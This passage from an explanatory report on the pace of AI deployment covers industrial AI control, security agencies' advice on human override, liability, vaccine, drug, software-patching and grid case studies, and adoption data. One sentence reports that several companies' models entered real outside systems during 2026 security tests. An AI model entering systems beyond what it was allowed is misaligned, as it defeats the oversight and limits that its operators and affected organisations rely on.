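In Japan, the automation company Yokogawa tried a similar program at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. For 35 days in early 2022, the program adjusted valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. Workers had been setting the valves by hand because ordinary automation had not coped well with the column. After a trial of nearly a year, the plant adopted the program permanently.

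| Equipment | What the program could change | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings, within limits chosen by operators | About 30% less cooling energy |
| Cooling systems at two commercial sites (DeepMind and Trane, 2022) | Cooling settings | 9% and 13% less energy |
| ENEOS Materials distillation column | A few valves | About 40% less steam than with manual control |

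These large savings came from equipment already in place, which is good evidence that better control can get more out of existing machines. The gains were largest where the old control was manual or crude. A power market that already calculates the cheapest schedule every five minutes has less to gain.

The programs had very little authority, however. They could choose a temperature or open a valve within a range that engineers had fixed, but they could not change that range, turn off the emergency systems or decide what the plant should make. Google's operators could leave AI control whenever they wanted, and the ordinary automation would take over. Because the limits were so tight, the owners only had to make sure that the program's worst permitted choice was tolerable, rather than trust the program more generally.

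### What security agencies advise

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US National Security Agency and the FBI joined them, along with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document is advice to the owners of power stations, water plants, factories and similar sites, and has no legal force of its own. It is organised around four principles:

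- Staff should understand how AI can fail, including how its accuracy can decline as conditions in the plant change, and should keep the skills to run the plant without it.
- Owners should use AI in operational technology only when it has a clear advantage over simpler methods. They should also find out where their data goes and what AI their suppliers have put into the equipment.
- Someone should be responsible for the AI, with rules for testing it before and after it goes into service.
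- People should be able to monitor the AI, override it and return to a safe state if it fails.

The agencies are much warier of language models than of the specialised programs that adjust cooling or valves. They say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so that the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into the plant. The AI could then study the data and advise an operator, who would enter the change.

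This advice is sensible for current models, given how often they fail at office work, but it would also limit a much better model. If every command must go through an operator, the plant can act only as quickly as the operator can read, and staff who approve hundreds of good recommendations in a row tend to stop checking them carefully. The agencies could relax the advice as evidence builds up. Owners could also ignore it, since it is not binding, particularly if a competitor was saving 40 per cent on steam.

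Consent is not the only way in, since several companies' models entered real outside systems during security tests in 2026.

### Who pays when a command does harm

An AI system can't be sued or own property, so people and companies bear the cost of its mistakes. Courts and regulators have so far tended to look first at whoever put the system to use. Knight Capital, the broker whose software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake in 2012, bore the trading loss and paid a $12 million penalty. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only about C$800, but the same reasoning would apply to a much more expensive promise.

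Liability for physical harm is harder to assign because several companies may have contributed. Suppose an AI opens a valve at the wrong moment and injures a worker. The plant's owner chose to connect the AI, an integration firm set its limits, a developer trained the model, and a manufacturer supplied a valve that should perhaps have been designed to reject the command. The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so liability depends mostly on state law about negligence and defective products. A court would ask, among other things, whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Non-binding advice such as the December 2025 principles may matter because a lawyer can cite it as a description of what a careful owner would have done.

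The European Union has gone further in making producers responsible. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. The directive protects individuals and does not cover property used only for business, so if an AI wrecked a factory's equipment, the factory would still depend on its contract with the supplier.

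Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer paid. Some insurers are also limiting their coverage of AI. Since January 2026, American insurers can use standard wording to exclude harm from generative AI, which produces text and images, from general business policies. An owner who cannot pass the risk to a supplier or an insurer has a good reason to keep a person in charge of dangerous steps, even if the AI is usually right.

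A simple calculation shows how much difference the size of the possible harm makes. Letting AI act alone is worthwhile, on average, only if

chance of a harmful error < gain from acting alone / cost of the harm

If skipping the approval saves $20 and the worst error costs $200, an owner can accept a failure rate of up to one in ten. If the worst error costs $2 million, the limit is one in 100,000. The same model could therefore be reliable enough to manage a company's calendar but far too unreliable to manage its boilers.

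### How reliability affects permission

Small error rates add up over long jobs. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

*p*ⁿ

At 99 per cent per step, 100 steps all succeed 37 per cent of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
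| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Human approval reduces errors but takes time. Suppose a job has 100 steps that each take the AI a minute. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each approval and catches nine in ten errors, which the AI then corrects immediately.

| Steps that a person approves | Time | Chance that every step succeeds | Chance of an error in the ten riskiest steps |
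|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour 40 minutes | 37% | 10% |
| The ten riskiest | 3 hours 20 minutes | 40% | 1% |
| All 100 | 18 hours 20 minutes | 90% | 1% |

Having a person approve only the 10 riskiest of the 100 steps hardly improves the chance of a perfect job, but it removes most of the danger and adds only a tenth of the time that approving every step would. This works only if the other 90 steps are easy to undo. Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent could also save a lot of time, because the AI would then do as well alone in under two hours as it had in 18 hours with a person approving every step.

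Real errors are not independent, though, and a good agent notices some of its mistakes and goes back to fix them. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems. In the Remote Labor Index, however, models' success rate is flat or rises slightly as projects take people longer, whereas it would be expected to fall if small errors were the main problem. Current models can finish some long programming and art projects in minutes, yet they cannot do some short jobs at all, such as transcribing music from a recording. For work this varied, an owner learns more by testing a model on the particular job than by counting the job's steps.

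Testing also takes time. If an AI makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials without an error. A payment company could run that many in an afternoon using copies of old transactions. Testing an AI on a decision that comes up once a day at a power station would take more than eight years, unless the owners trusted a simulator or let the AI make recommendations at many stations at once while people stayed in control.

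New versions make it harder for owners to rely on past tests. Epoch graded Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 in November, so an owner who had just finished testing the first would have had to decide how much of the evidence applied to the second. Owners of slow or dangerous equipment may therefore stay several versions behind, using a model they have tested rather than a better one they haven't.

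## Three large problems followed from idea to result

Making a vaccine, repairing insecure software and adding a power station to the grid all start with work at a computer, but the steps after that are very different. This makes the three problems a useful test of the three views. The tables below sort the steps into thinking (analysis, design and paperwork), software action, physical work, permission, and waiting (for a disease to take its course or for a place in a queue). Most steps mix several of these, so the tables name only the main ones.

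### The Covid vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared.

| Step | Main kind | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | Thinking | 2 |
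| Make the first doses and test their quality | Physical work | 42 |
| Get approval for the first trial and prepare it | Permission | 21 |
| Run early trials to find a safe dose, and set up the large one | Waiting | 133 |
| Run the large trial (Phase 3) | Waiting | 126 |
| Review the results | Permission and thinking | 18 |

Instant design would have saved two days. If AI had also made the review and the three weeks before the first injection instant, the total saving would have been 41 of the 342 days. By Amdahl's law, the vaccine would have arrived 1.14 times faster.

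The design relied on much more than two days of thinking. Researchers studying MERS, a related virus, had spent years working out how to hold the spike protein on the virus's surface in the right shape. People who expect fast change could fairly argue that AI would have been most useful then, preparing designs for many families of virus before an outbreak.

The trials took most of the 342 days, and biology accounts for only part of that. In Phase 3, volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted infections only from 14 days after the second dose, so no volunteer could contribute evidence for the first six weeks. The researchers then had to wait for enough people to fall ill. The roughly 14,000 placebo volunteers with usable data caught Covid at a rate of about 56 cases per 1,000 people per year, or roughly two cases a day. The plan called for 151 cases, which takes about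 70 days at that rate. Twice as many volunteers would have halved the 70 days but would not have shortened the six weeks.

Regulators also wanted two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of the volunteers. This rule had a biological reason, since most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

Doctors could have avoided waiting for chance infections by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers in what is called a challenge trial. British researchers ran the first one with this virus, but infected nobody until March 2021 because they first had to get ethical approval, grow a suitable stock of virus and find the right dose. They also used only a few dozen young, healthy volunteers, so the method would have shown little about older people or rare side effects.

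A bolder answer is that people could have taken the vaccine at their own risk as soon as Moderna could make it. More than 300,000 Americans had died of Covid by the time regulators authorised it, so the delay did great harm. But nobody knew in the spring which vaccines worked. The German company CureVac's vaccine used similar technology to target the same protein, but it prevented only 48 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for Moderna's. Scientists later blamed a low dose, the chemistry of the molecule and new variants of the virus. A much better reasoner might have foreseen some of this, but it would still have had to convince regulators without a trial.

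Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Moderna and its competitors were faster mainly because governments paid them to start manufacturing before the trials had finished, and because they overlapped steps that companies normally run one after another. Better organisation and more money saved years without advanced AI.

Even so, production and delivery took longer than the large trial. American states opened vaccination to all adults only in April 2021. By the end of that year, about half the world's people had completed a first course, but in the poorest countries fewer than one in ten had received a dose.

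### A drug that AI helped to design

Few diseases get as much money and official attention as Covid did. Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that gradually scars the lungs, has moved at a more ordinary pace. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose which protein to block and to design a molecule to block it. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in the Phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from then if all goes well.

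| Step | Main kind | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the protein and design the molecule (2019–21) | Thinking, with some laboratory work | 1.5 |
| Test safety in animals and prepare human trials (2021–22) | Physical work and permission | 1 |
| Test safety in healthy people (2022–23) | Waiting | 1.3 |
| Run a small trial in patients (2023–24) | Waiting | 1.4 |
| Analyse the results and prepare Phase 3 (2024–26) | Thinking and permission | 1.8 |
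| Run Phase 3 and get approval (from 2026) | Waiting and permission | 3.5 |

The total is about 10.5 years. If the design stage were instant, the process would be 1.17 times faster. Removing the long gap before Phase 3 as well would make it 1.46 times faster, although part of that gap was probably spent raising money and talking to regulators.

金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes the phase III trial of Rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Doctors at 47 Chinese centres plan to enrol 320 patients, treat them for 52 weeks and measure how quickly their lung capacity declines. The disease progresses slowly and readings vary from visit to visit, so a shorter trial could easily miss a real benefit.

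The cost of hurrying follows from a standard rule in statistics:

patients needed ∝ 1 / (difference between the groups)²

If the gap between treated and untreated patients grows steadily, a six-month trial would show only half the difference, so it would need about four times as many patients, or 1,280. A drug that worked twice as well could show the same difference in six months with the original 320. This is why Amodei expects better drugs to need shorter trials.

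Each patient's treatment takes only one of the remaining three to four years. The rest is spent finding patients, compiling the results and getting approval. If those steps took no time, the drug could reach patients in about a year, which would save more time than instant design would have. But a one-year trial may miss harms that appear only after longer use, so regulators would have to accept more uncertainty or keep studying the drug after approval.

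For a single treatment, both timelines support the view that steps outside AI's reach will limit the pace. Someone who expects faster progress could plausibly reply that AI could bring a hundred good drugs to trial at once, so patients would wait years for the first benefits and then receive many together. This fits Amodei's forecast of tenfold faster progress in medicine, but it would require far more trial capacity, since a hundred trials of this size would need 32,000 suitable patients and thousands of hospital teams.

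### Insecure software

An AI can search a program for a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use), write a fix and test it on a copy of the program, all without patients or a factory. If AI can bring rapid progress anywhere by operating existing infrastructure, it should be able to do so in software security.

AI has already made finding flaws much faster. On CyberGym, a test of this skill, AI models found fewer than 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to its strongest models to find and repair flaws. Anthropic itself also searches for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

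The security firm VulnCheck has checked Anthropic's public ledger of these findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the figures below, which are from 2 November 2026.

| Status in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
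| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| All findings listed | 7,349 |

Anthropic counted another 30,617 findings that it had not yet listed. Between 8 September and 2 November, its total grew by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is about 215 new findings a day and one fix every four days.

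These figures exaggerate the gap. VulnCheck itself found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Many of the reported flaws may also need no repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Curl is only one project, but its results don't support Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of its findings are genuine. Attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws.

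Even with these corrections, people cannot check reports as fast as AI produces them. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, which it attributed to a shortage of reviewers. It then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which moved much of the checking to them.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Checking reports accounted for only a small part of the delay.

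A PHP developer had noticed one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew how to attack it. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repairs that PHP's security team considered. One would have broken some existing programs, another might have let attackers overload a server, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintained. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months.

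Using AI, researchers at the security firm Calif developed working attacks and reported the flaws on 11 August 2026. Fixing them then became the security team's top priority, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

| Step | Main kind | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a flaw and try to agree on a repair | Thinking and permission | About two years, with long interruptions |
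| Go from Calif's report to a public fix | Thinking, software action and permission | 71 days |
| Install the fix | Software action and permission | Typically 87 days for flaws that attackers already use |

The last figure comes from *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026), which reports a study of many kinds of software by the credit-rating company Moody's. If PHP's users were typical, the process would take 158 days from report to installation. If every step before the public release were instant, the process would be 1.8 times faster. If AI also did the installing, the whole process might take a day or two, because no step requires waiting for something to grow or harden.

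Some of the 71 days had a purpose, however. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so the developers first gave the fix privately to large hosting companies. When the secret began to leak on 20 October, they moved the release forward by a day, to the 21st. Some attackers already knew about the flaw by then. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that Amazon had seen the first attempts to exploit it on 17 October.

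*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that the private distribution largely worked and that the flaws were fortunately hard to attack. There was no immediate wave of mass break-ins. But *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls by 28 October and reached a network linked to the US government.

Many operators spent the day of the release finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and whether it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The fixes covered only recent versions. Of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 disclosed a version too old to receive one. Their owners would have to upgrade first, which can break a website. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half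 of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix.

### Whether AI could close the repair gap

In the third quarter of 2026, 71 per cent of attacks that used a newly published vulnerability started within a week of its disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). AI would have to cut the typical time to install a patch by 92 per cent to bring it from 87 days down to seven.

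That is possible if owners let it act. AI could confirm a vulnerability report by attacking a copy of the program, so maintainers would have fewer false alarms to read. It can also write repairs, and Anthropic's scanner now sends proposed fixes with its reports (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). An AI with access to a company's servers could list what runs on each, test the fix on a copy and install it overnight. Phones and web browsers already update themselves in much the same way.

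PHP's developers had the harder problem of choosing whose software to disrupt. AI could test every option against thousands of extensions and rewrite the ones that broke, which would make the choice much easier. Calif's working attacks had already helped end two years of hesitation, so better evidence can also get changes approved sooner.

A faulty automatic fix sent everywhere at once could do as much damage as CrowdStrike's update did. Operators could try a fix on 1 per cent of machines first, then on 10 per cent, and still finish within a few days. Automatic repair would not reach some equipment, such as a forgotten server whose owner has left the company.

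Of the three problems, this one best supports the view that AI could act within months. Faster discovery of flaws has so far mostly lengthened the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed, which supports those who expect slow change. But AI can do most of the work in that queue, and the largest hosting companies could protect much of the internet without waiting for every small owner. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, also find that real attacks concentrate on a small share of flaws, so not every flaw is urgent.

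### Electricity supply

AI itself needs a lot of electricity. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency sees growth limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them.

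New power stations also have to wait to connect to the grid. In the United States, a typical project that started operating in 2023 had applied to connect nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024). The table below gives a simplified timeline for such a project. The division of the last two years is illustrative.

| Step | Main kind | Months |
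|---|---|---|
| Apply, wait for connection studies and sign an agreement | Thinking, waiting and permission | 36 |
| Get other permits and wait for equipment | Permission and physical work elsewhere | 10 |
| Build, connect and test | Physical work | 14 |

If half of the first three years is desk work that AI could make instant, the project would go 1.43 times as fast. If all three years disappeared, it would go 2.5 times as fast.

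Connection studies are slow because each new power station changes the flows on lines that others use, so engineers have to model it together with the projects ahead of it. Developers often apply for several sites and later drop most of them, and each withdrawal can force the engineers to repeat the work. Only about a fifth of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were operating by the end of 2023. AI could repeat the studies overnight. PJM, the largest American grid operator, started working with Google on AI tools for this work in 2025. But if applying became quick and cheap, developers might submit many more speculative projects, so PJM would probably also have to charge larger deposits.

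The supply of equipment is harder to speed up. In 2025 the IEA reported waits of two to three years for high-voltage cables and up to four for large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and local networks. Few factories make the largest transformers, and workers wind and assemble much of each one by hand. AI could improve the factories' schedules and standardise designs, but a large increase in output would need new factories and trained workers, or Binder's robots.

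Getting permission for long power lines can take even longer. Developers applied in 2008 to build SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, and received final federal approval in 2023. They planned to finish construction in 2026. Instant permission would have cut the project from 18 years to about three, whereas better engineering design could have saved only a small part of the 18 years.

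China has done the same physical work quickly. In 2024 it added about 277 gigawatts of solar capacity, more than the United States had ever installed. It used large factories, human crews and a government that wanted the projects built. This supports the view that very large physical growth can happen within a few years, though China had spent two decades building up those factories.

### Using the grid that already exists

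People who think AI could act through existing systems have a good reply to these delays. A grid needs enough power stations and lines for its busiest hours, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, estimated that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand, about a tenth of the country's peak, if the new customers cut their use when supplies were tight. The cuts would total 0.25 per cent of their yearly consumption, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours.

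Data centres could do much of this with software, by delaying AI training or moving it elsewhere. The estimate leaves out some limits on local power lines, so the real figure could be lower. It also depends on contracts that let the grid operator order the cuts. Still, it shows that software could make room for a large amount of new demand before anyone builds a power station.

Some companies avoid the connection queue by generating their own power. xAI used portable gas turbines to power its Colossus computing cluster in Memphis. Residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution and said the company needed permits for turbines it was already running. County officials approved permits for 15 of the turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site opened.

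Local opposition has since become much more organised. On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures restricting data centre construction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that they sided against the industry in nearly every one. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

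An AI could design a quieter data centre that used less water, and the centre's owner could offer to pay for new power lines. That might change some votes. But residents may not believe the offer, and a better design would not help where they do not want the building at all.

The votes are weak evidence about the whole country, because campaigners put measures on the ballot mostly where opposition was already strong. Binder would expect developers to move to friendlier places, and many probably will. But a new site needs its own land, permits and grid connection, so even a successful move can cause years of delay.

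At present, the evidence on electricity supports the view that people and institutions will set the pace. Binder forecasts that electricity generation could double about four years after robots and AI can do all the work, but a typical American power station now takes longer than that to go from application to operation. Binder could answer that robots would build the transformers and that a new industrial area could generate its own power, as xAI did on a small scale. That would work for anyone with suitable land and official support, but a company that depends on the public grid would still have to wait for its neighbours to agree.

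## Adoption, growth and forecasts

Case studies of a single vaccine or power station show which steps take longest, but not how common such delays are. National statistics cover the whole economy, but in much less detail. As of late 2026, they show that many businesses use AI, mostly lightly, with little effect so far on output or employment.

### How widely and how deeply businesses use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In mid-November 2025, 17.3 per cent said yes. In the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25 per cent did, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, Kent Applied's tabulation of the bureau's results. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the average over six surveys for firms with at least 250 employees had reached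 about 41 per cent by early October.

The bureau has changed its question twice, so comparisons over longer periods are unreliable. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent of businesses said yes. It then asked about any business function, which raised the figure to about 17 per cent almost at once. In October 2026, after a presidential order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Few respondents seem to have been confused by the new term, as the figure only went from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent.

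Other measures produce very different results. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) discusses a Federal Reserve note that compared three of them in late 2025. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds payment records from the company Ramp, and *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (CMS, 2026) reports official British figures.

| What the figure counts | Share using AI | When |
|---|---|---|
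| US businesses, each counted equally | 25% | October 2026 |
| US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | About 41% | Late 2025 |
| US businesses, weighted by number of staff | About 78% | Late 2025 |
| US businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| UK businesses with ten or more employees | 35% | Mid-2026 |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) applies Ramp's figure of more than half to all businesses. This overgeneralizes, because Ramp's customers are not a random sample.

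*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 per cent of American businesses with AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. AI use was lower in production, distribution and supply chains, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. AI has therefore spread least in the parts of a business where it would have to operate physical equipment. In Britain, the share of businesses using AI nearly tripled between late 2023 and mid-2026, but the number of AI technologies they used stayed about the same.

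The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and so far they have predicted this well. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent expected to be using it, and actual use matched that by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it when asked between December 2025 and May 2026. Actual use between June and early November was 20.6 to 25 per cent. If AI had started to remove the obstacles to its own adoption, as *The real AI deploys itself* predicts, use should have been well above what businesses expected.

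Individuals have taken up AI much faster than businesses have. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

### Output, productivity and jobs

So far AI has affected the American economy mainly by raising demand, through the building of data centres and the stock market boom that came with it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated both effects with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). About 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which add nothing to American output, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Furman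 thinks the stock market boom, which encouraged people to spend more, matters more. Together they had raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent.

This estimate measures the spending's effect on demand and excludes any productivity gains businesses get from AI. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". In *What If?*, Furman warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small effects and handles supply chains poorly. But an effect two or three times as large would still be tiny compared with the doublings that Binder and Forethought forecast.

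American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019. In July 2026 Furman told the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 that AI had perhaps contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, attributed none of the gains of 2024 and 2025 to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also attributes most of the recent improvement to developments before generative AI spread.

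Few businesses report any effect on jobs. When the Census Bureau asked how AI had changed their total employment over six months, 95.7 per cent said it had made no difference, 2.3 per cent said it had raised employment and 2.0 per cent said it had lowered it. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. In Britain, 4 per cent of businesses using AI said it had reduced their headcount, according to The Next Web.

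These averages could hide large changes in particular jobs. Call centre work is almost entirely digital, so it should be among the first work that AI replaces. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, a fall of about 2 per cent a year after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Noah Smith noted that long-distance trucking employs slightly more Americans than it did a decade ago. This difference fits the idea that AI replaces desk work first, but call centre employment is falling slowly given that software could in principle do the whole job.

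### Why the same figures suit all three views

In April 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasts about AGI. Language models drafted the review under human direction. The review treats the speed of diffusion as one of three questions that divide experts. The arguments on each side resemble those of *The real AI deploys itself* and of Narayanan and Kapoor. People who expect slow diffusion add that signing up for a chatbot is very different from rebuilding a business around one.

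The adoption figures look like good evidence for slow diffusion, because many businesses have AI but few have changed much. Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. AI has become far better at programming since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

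Someone who expects change within months can reply that all these figures describe AI that people have to set up, supervise and correct. The argument for rapid change applies only once AI can do a whole remote job as well as a good employee, and none of this AI can do that yet. Furman told Yicai (第一财经) that perhaps a tenth of firms had already worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI. The rest could follow quickly if a better model worked it out for them.

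The data centre boom is encouraging for people who expect robots and factories to come first, because it shows how fast investors can pay for physical things when they expect a return. But over the past year, spending on building factories fell by 22 per cent and spending on warehouses by 13 per cent, adjusted for costs, according to Furman. This doesn't contradict Binder, who wouldn't expect the explosion to start until machines can do all the work, but it does mean that very little of the building has begun in advance.

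The data therefore support the slow view of present-day AI but are weak evidence about AGI. Sarma and colleagues doubt that adoption figures can gradually settle the dispute, and suggest that people may have to wait for much more capable systems and see how they handle the obstacles. That is probably too pessimistic. AI has improved a great deal in two years, so researchers can already check whether businesses get the newest models working sooner than similar businesses did with older ones.

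### Electric motors and personal computers

Both sides cite the history of earlier technologies. Conversable Economist notes that Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s and that electricity had transformed factories and cities about fifty years later. Computers took less time, and the figures for their use at work come from American household surveys.

| Technology | Start | Spread | Clear gain in US productivity |
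|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | First public power stations, early 1880s | About 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900, over half by 1920, about four fifths by 1930 | 1920s |
| Personal computers | IBM PC, 1981 | A quarter of workers used a computer at work in 1984, about half in 1997 | About 1995 to 2004 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | About 41% of workers used it for their jobs in late 2025 | Small or none by late 2026 |

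About two fifths of American workers used generative AI three years after ChatGPT appeared, compared with a quarter who used a computer three years after the IBM PC appeared. Generative AI has spread faster by this measure, which is unsurprising because workers in 2022 already had computers and internet connections.

AI adoption looks less advanced when compared with that of electric motors, because the figures for motors measure how much of the work electricity did, not how many factories had a motor. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. That is about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, close to electric motors' share of factory work in 1900. The comparison is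 rough, since an AI agent can work for hours while its user does something else.

Electric motors spread slowly partly because factory owners already had working steam engines and buildings designed around them, so many waited until the old plant wore out. An office that adopts AI has much less to replace, but a factory or power station has nearly as much as a factory did in 1900. The spread of electric motors is therefore a better guide to AI adoption in heavy industry than in call centres.

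### What forecasters assume

The shortest recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028.

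The forecasters changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic is now improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI itself. The AI Futures Project calculated from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4 per cent even in its most aggressive model. METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate.

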